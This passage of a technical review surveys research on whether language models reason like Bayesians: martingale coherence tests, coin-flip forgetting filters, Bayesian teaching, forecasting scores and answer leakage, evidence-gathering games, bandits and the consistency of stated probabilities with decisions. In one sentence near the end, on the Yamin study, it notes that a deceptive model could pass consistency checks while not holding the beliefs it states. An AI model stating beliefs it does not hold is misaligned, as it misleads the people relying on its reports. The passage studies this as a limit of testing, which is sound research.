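The LSTMs and small transformers in the earlier experiments learned from tasks that researchers had generated, so the researchers knew the prior and could calculate the right forecast. A language model learns from a huge collection of human text whose distribution nobody can write down, so nobody can calculate the exact posterior predictive for ordinary text or directly measure how far a model's predictions are from it.

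The correct forecast for the next toss in a list of coin tosses depends on how the list was produced. Suppose a text lists three heads and one tail. If a real coin produced the list and all biases were equally likely beforehand, the next toss will be heads with probability 2/3. But the writer may have made the list up, and people who invent coin tosses tend to alternate too often. A perfect forecaster of text would allow for both possibilities, so its forecast could differ from 2/3 even if it updated correctly. Most language models also go through later training that rewards good answers instead of accurate forecasts of text, which changes their probabilities.

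Researchers get around this by testing for coherence, which doesn't require knowing the prior, or by setting tasks whose hypotheses are clear enough to supply a reference answer.

### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, derived a coherence test for exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information. Repeated tosses of one coin are an example. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows that, under mild conditions, anyone who treats a sequence as exchangeable must forecast like a Bayesian who believes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed but unknown distribution. Such a forecaster has the martingale property:

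$$P(x_{n+1} = x \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = P(x_{n+k} = x \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

Under Bayes' rule, after n observed flips of a coin, the forecast for the next flip equals the forecast for any later one. To get the later forecast from a language model, one lets the model generate the flips in between, feeds them back to it, and averages its forecasts over many such continuations. The generated flips add no information about the coin, so the average forecast should not change.

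After three heads and one tail, the Bayesian forecast of heads, starting from a uniform prior, is 2/3. Another head would raise it to 5/7 and another tail would lower it to 4/7, so the average forecast after the next toss is still 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3. Suppose a language model starts at 2/3 but moves to 0.80 after a head and 0.50 after a tail. After one toss that it generates itself, its average forecast rises to 0.70, even though it has received no new data. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination. They imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the generated results drift towards recovery, the company will mistake the drift for evidence that the drug works.

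The researchers checked two consequences of the property. The average generated outcome should be the same at every later position, and a generated head should be as informative about a distant toss as about the next one. They compared six models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4, with a reference Bayesian model that generated continuations in the same way. They ran GPT-4 on only some of the tests.

| Data | Real observations | Generated observations | Result |
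|---|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time | 50 | 25 | Most models passed, but GPT-4 failed on two of the three coins |
| The same coins | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Normally distributed numbers | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Patient records in words, with a symptom and a disease | 80 | 40 | Violations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

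In other settings, GPT-3.5 also departed from the reference on normally distributed numbers. On the coins, the largest GPT-3 model did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, later training that teaches models to follow requests, may explain this order.

In a third check, on epistemic uncertainty, the researchers estimated the coin's bias from each generated continuation and measured how much the estimates varied. For a Bayesian, this spread shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of real observations. It shrank more slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when given few tosses. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

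### What a violation rules out

Falck and colleagues show that these models did not both treat the data as exchangeable and update by Bayes' rule. They conclude that this falsifies the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian, but the models could still have been updating by Bayes' rule over other hypotheses, for instance that the coin's bias drifts or that a person is inventing the list. Any forecaster, including each of these models, is Bayesian for some prior chosen after the fact. The test is informative because it fixes the assumption of exchangeability in advance.

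Small lapses also add up over long continuations. If a model has a 1% chance of straying from the task at each step, the chance that it does so at least once is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. For this reason, Falck and colleagues kept most continuations short and removed outliers. The short-run failures on normally distributed numbers and patient records are therefore stronger evidence than the long-run failures on coins. The checks detect whether a deviation exists but don't show how much it reduces accuracy.

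Passing the test is also weak evidence that a model updates by Bayes' rule. A model that always forecasts 50% would pass both martingale checks, as would one that steadily forgets.

### Coin flips and short memories

The best-known defence of the Bayesian view is *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025), which measured the probabilities that several small open models gave to "heads" and "tails". With no tosses in the prompt, every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias hardly helped the models without instruction tuning, which gave heads about 60% to 80% whatever the stated bias. Showing example tosses worked better. Three tosses improved the forecasts considerably, although even 100 did not bring them all the way to the true bias.

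To study the updates themselves, the researchers used 100 tosses in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. They fitted a Bayesian filter with a forgetting factor γ. The filter keeps a running count of heads, α, and of tails, β. At each toss it multiplies both counts by γ, then adds one to the count for the side that came up. Its forecast for heads is α/(α + β). With γ = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and with a lower γ old tosses gradually lose influence.

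The best-fitting factors ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. A factor of 0.91 gives the filter an effective memory of about 11 tosses, and a factor of 0.31 about one and a half. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models mostly update correctly and that bad priors cause most of the error, but their fits make this hard to accept for a fixed coin. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had a factor of 0.88. On a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the forecast of a filter with that factor would keep varying, with a standard deviation of about 0.11, however many tosses it processed. By contrast, the standard deviation of a Bayesian's forecast would fall to about 0.04 after 100 tosses.

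But the coin in this experiment changed, and a Bayesian who suspects a change also discounts old tosses. The fits therefore don't show that the models discount old tosses as quickly when the coin stays the same.

A forgetful filter also passes the martingale test. If α = 3, β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the forecast is 0.75. It becomes 0.83 after a generated head and 0.50 after a generated tail, and the average weighted by the probability of each outcome is still 0.75. But the filter's forecast depends on the order of the tosses, unlike that of a Bayesian who assumes a fixed coin. Shuffling the tosses would reveal the difference, as would checking how quickly uncertainty shrinks.

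In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters one coin toss per turn in a 100-turn conversation. The reference forecast after h heads in n tosses was (h + 1)/(n + 2). All the models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction, and the larger ones distinguished the coins more clearly. The smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models often gave probabilities near 0% or 100% for coins with biases of 25% or 75%.

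The models may overshoot even if their beliefs about the coin are accurate. The researchers prompted the models to predict the next flip and took the probability they gave to "heads" as their estimate of the coin's bias. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best single prediction is always heads. A model that has learned to choose the best answer could therefore put nearly all its probability on heads while believing that the bias is 75%.

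Other results from the same benchmark are harder to explain away. Some small models gave visibly different forecasts when they saw the same tosses in one prompt instead of one per turn. In another task, the models read a person's account of a social conflict and judged who was at fault. They leaned towards that person more when they took part in a simulated conversation than when they only observed the same evidence. In a task on film ratings, larger models were better at working out which of four types a user belonged to, but this did not reliably improve their forecasts of the user's rating for one held-out film. Some gap from the reference was inevitable in that task because the models saw only each type's average ratings, while the reference used the full distributions.

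### Teaching a model with Bayesian guesses

All of these models learned whatever updating they do as a side effect of other training. In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, Linlu Qiu and colleagues directly trained language models to update their beliefs. In their task, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. The user gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, which allows at most 625 combinations, and prefers the flight with the highest weighted sum. After every recommendation, the assistant learns which flight the user wanted.

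An ideal Bayesian assistant starts with a prior over the weights and updates it after each round. If the user chooses a cheap flight with two stops over an expensive direct one, combinations that give more weight to stops than to price become less probable. The assistant then recommends the flight with the highest expected value. Because a flight's value is a weighted sum of its features, the recommendation depends on the assistant's current beliefs only through the average weight of each feature.

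Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same language model, one to give the user's true choice in each round and the other to reproduce the Bayesian assistant's recommendation, including its wrong guesses in the early rounds.

The advantage of training on the Bayesian assistant's guesses, even though some are wrong, is probably that they contain less noise than users' true choices, which matters most when training data are limited. Suppose the evidence so far gives the three flights probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% of being the user's choice. Across many conversations with this evidence, users choose the likeliest flight only half the time, so a model trained on their choices needs many examples to learn which recommendation is best. If the likeliest flight also has the highest expected value, the Bayesian assistant recommends it every time. By the log-loss derivation, a model trained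 on enough true choices would also learn the 50/30/20 split.

### Behaviour, beliefs and computation

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models from the flight study to see how they reached their recommendations. Their four requirements were that the model make the choices a Bayesian would make, represent the right beliefs, use those beliefs, and turn them into a choice by expected value. The main results are for Gemma-2 9B.

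| Measure | Trained on Bayesian guesses | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian recommendation | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Divergence of decoded beliefs from the Bayesian's, after four rounds | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Response to an implanted belief (balanced accuracy) | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Agreement when an exact calculation uses the decoded beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 |

Chance agreement is 0.33, and the model without fine-tuning was close to it. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either fine-tuned model, as Bayes' rule requires. The first row slightly favours the model trained on Bayesian guesses, because it was trained to agree with the Bayesian assistant. When this model disagreed with the assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and only 17% to the assistant's last choice. For the model trained on true choices,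 these figures were 48% and 26%.

For the second requirement, the researchers trained linear probes to decode the Bayesian assistant's beliefs from the network's hidden layers. The probes could decode these beliefs from the middle layers of both fine-tuned models but not from the original model, so they were not simply computing the beliefs themselves. But decoding a belief doesn't show that the network uses it, and the accuracy of the decoded beliefs didn't predict how closely a model's choices followed the Bayesian policy.

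Testing the third requirement therefore took an intervention. The researchers averaged the hidden states from 500 conversations with a strong belief about one feature, for instance that the user wants a low price. They blended this average into the network during a new conversation and checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief called for it and stayed the same otherwise. A network unaffected by the blending would score about 0.5, because it would be right only in the cases that call for no change. The model trained on Bayesian guesses scored 0.77 and the other model 0.52. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

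To test the last step, the researchers put the decoded beliefs into the Bayesian assistant's formula. For the model trained on Bayesian guesses, this raised the score only from 0.84 to 0.86, so its choices already used nearly all the belief information that the probes could read. The score for the model trained on true choices rose more, from 0.69 to 0.78, so its beliefs contained useful information that its choices didn't fully use.

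Transplanting beliefs between the models gave similar results. Implants from the model trained on Bayesian guesses raised the other model's score from 0.52 to 0.61, and implants in the opposite direction lowered the Bayesian-trained model's score from 0.77 to 0.61. Better beliefs therefore explain some of the difference between the models, and how each model uses its beliefs probably explains some of the rest. The two models may also encode the same belief somewhat differently, which would weaken any transplant.

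The evidence gets weaker from the first requirement to the last. Tsvilodub and colleagues say that the better model meets the third and fourth only in part. An implant worked only when they spread it over 33 positions and eight layers, and changing a single position in a single layer had no effect. To test whether the model updates after each round or gathers all the evidence at once, they blocked the information flow that one method or the other would need. Agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.56 when the model could only update round by round, and to 0.68 when it could only gather the evidence all at once. Gathering it all at once fits better, but neither method fully describes the network. The claim that ordinary training on correct answers *cannot* produce usable Bayesian beliefs goes beyond the evidence, because the comparison doesn't show what more data of that kind would do.

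### Measuring belief errors in current models

The flight models are small by current standards. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts listed past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome. The model estimated the probability of the outcome for a new case and, in a separate conversation, made a decision with stated costs.

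Sun and colleagues divide the loss from a bad decision into two parts, which together they call total regret. Belief loss is the extra expected loss from acting on the model's stated probability instead of the right one. The optimization residual is the further loss from the model's actual choice compared with the choice its stated probability implies. Total regret is an optimality gap, as this report uses the term.

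Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 3, a miss has a loss of 7 and the true probability is 0.4. The expected loss is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for raising the alarm and 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 for staying silent. Raising the alarm has the lower expected loss whenever the probability is above 0.3. A model that reports 0.25 and stays silent has a belief loss of 1.0 and no residual. If it reports 0.25 but raises the alarm, the belief loss is still 1.0 but the residual is −1.0, so the total is zero even though the reported probability is wrong.

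On problems with at most one feature, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort made no errors that led to a loss, and neither did Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort. These models began to make such errors as the number of features grew, and most of the resulting loss was belief loss.

Some of that loss may arise because the model reasonably considered different hypotheses from the researchers. The benchmark's known posterior relies on the fact that only the *number* of active features affects the outcome, which the prompt doesn't mention. When Sun and colleagues recalculated the right answers on the assumption that it matters which features are active, the belief loss fell.

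The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on this task, a weather task and a clinical task. Rewarding accurate probabilities reduced belief loss in all three, but improved decisions less. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but left the stated beliefs almost as inaccurate as before.

### Distilling a Bayesian teacher

Another approach is to have the model write down its beliefs. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, built a small Bayesian program that asks questions and updates its beliefs after each answer, then trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate it. The program is variational, meaning it restricts its beliefs to a simple family of distributions and picks the member closest to the true update. To represent film preferences, for example, it stores only an average and a spread for each of eight weights. It asks the question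 with the highest expected information gain, the same mutual information used to measure epistemic uncertainty in the bandit problem.

The student was trained on synthetic conversations with the teacher, with a scratchpad giving the teacher's current beliefs before each question or decision. The test used three tasks from a public benchmark: identifying hidden logic circuits, recommending a film and finding a secret word.

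| Result | Before training | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with all circuits identified | 0% | 93% | 100% |
| Rank of the recommended film (0 is best, 1 is worst) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Guesses to find the secret word | 32.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

The word came from a list of 40, so going through the list would take 20.5 guesses on average. The original model did worse than that.

The scratchpad made little difference on the circuits, where the answers reveal most of the solution. A student that copied only the teacher's actions succeeded there 92% of the time. In tasks whose final decision required more inference, students without a scratchpad gathered plenty of information but failed to turn it into a good decision. Giving the teacher exact posteriors instead of approximate ones didn't reliably produce a better student. A 70-billion-parameter language model was a clearly worse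 teacher than the Bayesian program.

These are large gains for a small model, but they are specific to the tasks it was trained on. When the researchers left one task out of training, the student showed little of the skill on it. They also disclose that test-set results influenced a few design choices, including adding beliefs to the film student's training, so the film result may be slightly optimistic.

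### Forecasting real events

For real events, such as elections or market prices, nobody knows the right posterior. The usual yardstick is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

so honest forecasts do best. With q = 0.7, forecasting 0.7 scores 0.21 on average and forecasting 0.9 scores 0.25. Even a perfect forecaster gets the second term, and since nobody knows q, nobody knows how much of a score is avoidable error.

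*Foresight Arena*, a company paper by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), uses a standard split of the score into the uncertainty of the outcomes, plus calibration error, minus resolution. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose half of the events have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance. Always forecasting 50% is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so it scores 0.25. Forecasting each event's actual chance is also calibrated but has a resolution of 0.16, so it scores 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09.

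*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, giving them only the question and no way to search for news. Lower scores are better. On questions that closed on or after 30 June 2025, always stating the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored 0.216. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183, Sonnet 4.5 0.186, Sonnet 4.6 0.189 and Opus 4.6 0.192. The smaller Qwen2.5 model scored 0.234, worse than the overall frequency, and the larger one scored 0.210, which was not significantly better. The Claude models therefore had some information about the individual questions, but not much, and the newer versions did no better than the older ones.

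The study has no human baseline, and the most direct comparison with people uses models from 2024. According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) scored 0.096 on the ForecastBench benchmark and the general public scored about 0.121. The best models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, scored about 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast on market questions and 0.136 when they couldn't. Li and colleagues cite later work, up to 2025, in which fine-tuning and larger models narrowed but did not close the gap with superforecasters. The 2024 scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and they aren't comparable with the Polymarket scores because the questions differ in difficulty.

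Leaked answers can make a model look like a much better forecaster than it is. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of leakage in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. In feature leakage, the input contains information from after the forecast date, such as a news article that mentions the result. In parametric leakage, the model saw the outcome during training. A model that would score 0.20 without leakage will score 0.16 (lower is better) if it has memorized a fifth of the outcomes. That improvement is larger than the difference between superforecasters and the public on ForecastBench.

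The Polymarket study doesn't rule out parametric leakage, where a model has already learned the outcomes in training. It treats questions from 30 June 2025 onwards as new to every Claude model, but lists training cutoffs of July 2025 for Sonnet 4.5, August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6. Only Opus 4.1, with an estimated cutoff of March 2025, couldn't have learned any of the outcomes. It had the best score, so leakage probably didn't help the others much.

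Li and colleagues see signs of memory in a different pattern. Heavily traded questions were no harder than obscure ones before the cutoff but harder after it, as one would expect if models remember famous events. However, the larger Qwen model showed the same pattern even though the study treats both periods as later than that model's cutoff, so memory can't be the whole explanation.

Testing models only on events that haven't happened yet prevents both kinds of leakage, but it takes time for enough forecasts to resolve. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02 over the market price requires about 350 resolved forecasts. An advantage of 0.01 requires about four times as many. Many published comparisons are much smaller. In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues reported that the combined forecasts of 12 language models were statistically indistinguishable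 from those of a human crowd, but they had only 31 questions. If the forecasts vary as much as in the market calculation, a test of that size can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.07, which is nearly three times the gap between superforecasters and the public.

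## How well language models gather evidence and act on it

The language models in the previous section mostly received evidence that someone else had chosen. An agent that chooses its own evidence can fail by looking in the wrong place or by misreading what it finds, and its success rate alone doesn't show which of these happened.

### The four-button task

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separate the two kinds of failure with a game. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and green 10%, and the other three show each colour half the time. The player presses one button per round for between 2 and 15 rounds, then says which button they think favours red. Some buttons may be hidden in each round, but at least one is always available. Presses earn no reward, so their only use is to improve the final answer.

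Each red result multiplies the odds that the pressed button is the biased one, relative to any other button, by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each green result divides them by five. If the player first presses A and it shows red, A's probability rises from 25% to 37.5%. If only one press remains, pressing B is useless, because even a red result would only make B as likely as A. Pressing A again raises the chance of a correct answer to 44%, because the player can switch to another button if the result is green.

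In this game it is always optimal to press the most probable button available and to name the most probable one at the end. Guiomar and colleagues established this with Bellman's equation, working backwards through all 490,314 possible tallies of red and green results. The optimal player is right in 41.7% of games with two presses and 83.4% of games with fifteen, and averages 67.8% over all lengths. In some variants with a weaker bias or fewer hidden buttons, the same rule falls short of the optimum by up to 0.23 percentage points.

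To find the source of a player's errors, the researchers gave the results of that player's presses to a perfect Bayesian, which then named a button. The *sampling loss* is how far this Bayesian falls short of the optimal player, which also chooses the presses. The *inference loss* is how far the player falls short of this Bayesian. The two losses add up to the player's optimality gap.

The 46 people in the study played 100 games each and were correct about 61% of the time. The language models were all from 2025 or earlier, and each played at least 1,400 games per condition. Eight of them let the user set how long they reason before answering. The table gives losses in percentage points for four of these models.

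| Player | Sampling loss | Inference loss | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 7.9 | 11.4 | 19.3 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 4.1 | 1.2 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 7.3 | 15.6 | 22.9 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 6.4 | 1.9 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, low effort | 7.4 | 22.8 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high effort | 4.6 | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| Grok 3 mini, low effort | 6.2 | 1.7 | 7.9 |
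| Grok 3 mini, high effort | 4.5 | 2.0 | 6.5 |

Extended reasoning cut inference loss by an average of 10.9 points across the eight models, but cut sampling loss by only 3.0. With high effort, the models were about as successful as people, but people chose their presses almost optimally and lost accuracy in the final answer, while the models lost more in choosing what to press. Every model had a higher sampling loss than people, although the difference was not statistically significant for Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort.

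Reasoning removed 10.9 points of inference loss but only 3.0 points of sampling loss, partly because there was more inference loss to remove. At low effort, the eight models averaged about 13.9 points of inference loss and about 8.0 points of sampling loss. Reasoning therefore removed nearly four fifths of the inference loss and a little over a third of the sampling loss. The difference is still clear when measured in proportions, but it is smaller than when measured in points.

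The models pressed badly, but not because they put less effort into pressing than into answering. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of reasoning for each press, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer.

One published game shows how reasoning helps a model answer correctly. Button A had shown three reds and one green, C five reds and two greens, and B and D one of each. By Bayes' rule, A had a 44% probability of being the right answer and C had 29%. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b wrote that C had come up red twice and answered C. At high effort, it counted every result and correctly answered A, reasoning that A had the larger share of reds (75% against 71%).

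Comparing the share of reds from each button can give a different answer from Bayes' rule. It would favour a button with one red from a single press over a button with nine reds from ten, although the second is about 22 times as likely to be the biased one. The written reasoning may also differ from the computation that produced the answer, so one written trace is weak evidence about the model's method.

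### Memory and choice

Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a small behavioural model to each player's choices. Each result changes the log-probability of every button, and a player with perfect memory adds up these changes with equal weights. The parameter β describes departures from equal weighting. If β is positive, the player is forgetful, and evidence from s rounds ago has weight e^(−βs). With β = 0.5, evidence from three rounds ago keeps only 22% of its weight. If β is negative, the player is stubborn, and evidence from round u has weight e^(β(u−1)). With β = −0.5, the result of the fourth press has only 22% of the weight of the first.

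Another parameter, κ, sets how strictly the final answer follows the player's memory. For a player with perfect memory and no favourite button, the probability of naming button k is

$$\pi_k \propto p_k^{\,\kappa}$$

where p_k is the posterior probability that k is the biased button. In the game above, a player with κ = 0 ignores the evidence and names A 25% of the time. With κ = 1, the player names A 44% of the time, which matches its posterior probability. With κ = 10, the figure is almost 99%. The best fit to the optimal player was 10.5.

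A separate parameter, m, does the same for presses, and its influence grows during the game as results come in. The behavioural model also allows for favourite buttons, a tendency to repeat the last press, and lapses in which a player chooses a hidden button.

Extended reasoning generally moved β towards zero and raised κ, so the models weighted the evidence more evenly and their answers followed it more strictly. It changed m less. The fitted parameters explain bad answers (inference loss) much better than bad presses (sampling loss). Differences in κ accounted for 63% of the variation in inference loss between language models, while β accounted for 27% of the variation in sampling loss and m for 8%.

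The same framework shows why bad presses do less harm than bad inferences. When the researchers started from the optimal player's parameters and lowered κ, the inference loss rose by 39 points. Lowering m raised the sampling loss by only 7. Somewhat careless presses still produce useful evidence, but that evidence is wasted if the player ignores it at the end.

The study uses only one set of probabilities, which limits how far its results apply to other tasks. A different set could change both the optimal strategy and the effect of reasoning. Another limitation is that the people used a graphical interface that blocked hidden buttons, whereas the models could choose one by mistake and waste a round. These mistakes don't account for the main result, because reasoning still reduced inference loss by 10.4 points and sampling loss by 3.9 points when the games containing them were excluded.

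### Exploring in bandits

In a bandit problem, unlike the four-button game, every pull earns a reward as well as information. A 2024 study by Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested whether language models explore in this setting. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models in that study could explore, but their success depended heavily on elaborate prompts and on whether someone had summarised the history of rewards for them.

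Sasso and colleagues tried a much smaller change to the prompt. One prompt told the model to maximise reward "by pulling the arm with the highest probability of success", and the other "by finding out which arm has the highest probability of success". They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 on bandits with three and five arms, whose success probabilities were uniformly distributed. With the first prompt, the models often settled early on a poor arm. The second prompt improved exploration considerably, and GPT-4 had the lowest regret of the four models.

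On bandits with two arms, GPT-4 with this prompt performed about as well as standard algorithms when the arms' success probabilities differed by 0.4 or more, but had higher regret than those algorithms when the probabilities differed by 0.2. Halving the difference means that about four times as many pulls are needed to detect it, but the standard algorithms faced the same difficulty.

Those algorithms were Thompson sampling and UCB. UCB is one of the bonus-based algorithms that Jacko compared with the computed optimum, and it falls well short of that optimum. A language model that performs as well as UCB could therefore still have a large optimality gap.

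### When the names of the arms matter

An ordinary bandit algorithm gives the same results whatever the arms are called, but a language model reads the names and has learned from training what to expect from them. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) measured the effect of arm names on Qwen3-32B (2025), OLMo-3.1-32B (2025) and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (2026). Each bandit had three arms with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In the simplest version, an arm gave the same reward every time, so one pull was enough to learn its value.

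The researchers named the arms in four ways. Random strings such as "f4tjo5" served as a control. The other names were ranks ("Highest", "Intermediate", "Lowest"), positive or negative adjectives, and descriptions that suggest a payoff, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" for fields on a farm. Each of these three kinds had a helpful version, in which the best arm had the most promising name, and a misleading version, in which the names of the best and worst arms were swapped.

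The table shows regret in a clothing recommendation task, on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best arm) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

| Model | Random strings | Ranks, helpful | Ranks, misleading | Descriptions, helpful | Descriptions, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

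UCB scored 0.15 throughout, which is exactly the loss from trying each arm once in a ten-turn episode and then staying with the best. Qwen and Gemini scored almost the same as UCB when the arms were named with random strings, so they could explore well when the names gave no information about the arms. OLMo explored little in this task even with random strings, and with misleading ranks it chose the worst arm every time.

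Names usually carry information, so a Bayesian with a sensible prior would start with the arm called "Highest". Austin and colleagues are therefore too strict when they count any influence of the names as a departure from reward-driven choice. The test should instead measure how sure the agent has to be before it stops checking.

Suppose an agent knows that the rewards of the best and worst arms differ by 50, but doesn't know either reward. It also knows that the ranks are either correct or exactly reversed. It has pulled "Highest" once and has nine turns left. Trying "Lowest" loses 50 once if the ranks are correct, but gains 50 on each of the nine turns if they are reversed. The agent should therefore try "Lowest" whenever it gives a reversal a probability above 10%. A longer game would lower this threshold.

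The models' behaviour would be right if names were reliable enough, and the results in the table also show how reliable they would have to be. Qwen's average regret is lower with ranks than with random strings only if the ranks are helpful at least 83% of the time. For Gemini with descriptions, the figure is 84%.

A warning that names might be misleading should make an agent trust them less. When Austin and colleagues gave models this warning, the models tended to try only slightly more arms. This weak response is better evidence of a fault than the reliance on names itself. Adding "Make sure to explore" increased the number of arms tried substantially, but then the models were no longer deciding for themselves whether to explore. Both changes usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and increased it when they were helpful, though the size of the effect varied a great deal between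 models and tasks.

The sign of the reward also affected exploration. When the researchers replaced the rewards with −25, −50 and −75, the models explored much more, although the differences between the arms were the same. In a follow-up test that varied the first reward between −2 and 2, Qwen and OLMo became much more likely to switch arms as soon as that reward fell below zero. An agent that doesn't know the scale of the rewards could reasonably take a negative number as a bad sign, so whether this switching is reasonable again depends on the prior.

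Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times and say that firm statistical claims would need more runs. The difference between 0.16 and 0.90 is too large for this to matter much, but small differences in the table mean little. They mention earlier attempts to improve exploration by fine-tuning, including one by Allen Nie and colleagues in 2025, but they tested models without such training.

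### Scores against human players

In the four-button task, GPT-5 mini at high effort was right slightly more often than people were, but still scored about 5 points below the optimum. Without an exact calculation of the optimum, it might have seemed to have no room to improve. Individual people scored between about 37% and 77%. The highest score exceeds the optimum because an optimal player's score over 100 games varies by chance, with a standard deviation of nearly 5 points.

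Nobody can compute the optimum for most games, and human scores are a poor substitute because their distance from the optimum varies between games. Sasso and colleagues compared GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with people and with Rainbow, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on Atari games with infrequent rewards. The Rainbow scores below come from 25 million training steps.

| Game | GPT-4o | Rainbow | People |
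|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 21 | 32 | 29.6 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,513 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 500 | 2,405 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 544 | 4,753 |

In Freeway and Venture, the human score is not the maximum, since Rainbow beat it. In Montezuma's Revenge, people scored almost nine times as high as Rainbow, but that doesn't show how close they came to the best possible play.

People and models also start from different priors. People bring knowledge from other games and from life, such as that keys open doors, while models have what they learned in training. A model could therefore lose to people and still be optimal for its own prior, or beat them and be far from optimal. A rising score against human players is evidence of progress, but it doesn't measure how far the model still is from optimal play.

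When GPT-4o failed at these games, it usually understood them. In Montezuma's Revenge, it correctly stated that it had to fetch a key but couldn't time its jumps. Sasso and colleagues call this a "knowing–doing gap". GPT-4o lacked fine motor control, which text-only decisions don't require. Other researchers have looked for such a gap in tasks where carrying out the action takes no skill.

### Does a stated probability explain a decision?

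Suppose a doctor asks a model for the probability that a patient has heart disease, and later asks whether to diagnose it. Sun and colleagues measured the loss from each answer using known probabilities and stated costs. A different test checks only whether the two answers are consistent, which doesn't require knowing the correct posterior or the costs the model is using.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, February 2026) derives two conditions for this. The first, *sufficiency*, is that once we know the model's stated probability, also knowing its decision should not help us predict whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model states a 30% probability of illness for each patient in a large group and diagnoses some of them. If 45% of those it diagnoses turn out to be ill, compared with 20% of the rest, its decisions used information that its stated probabilities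 left out.

The second condition is that as the stated probability of illness rises, the model's choices should shift consistently towards actions that are relatively more valuable if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, an observer who sees only the stated probabilities, the decisions and the outcomes could not distinguish the model from a nearly rational agent that sincerely holds those beliefs. The proof allows the agent to have any preferences about outcomes and to choose somewhat randomly. Meeting both conditions therefore doesn't show that the model holds the beliefs it states, and a skilled deceiver could also meet them.

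The study tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children, with 200 cases each and five repetitions. Each model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. It gave probabilities and decisions in separate conversations so that one answer couldn't influence the other.

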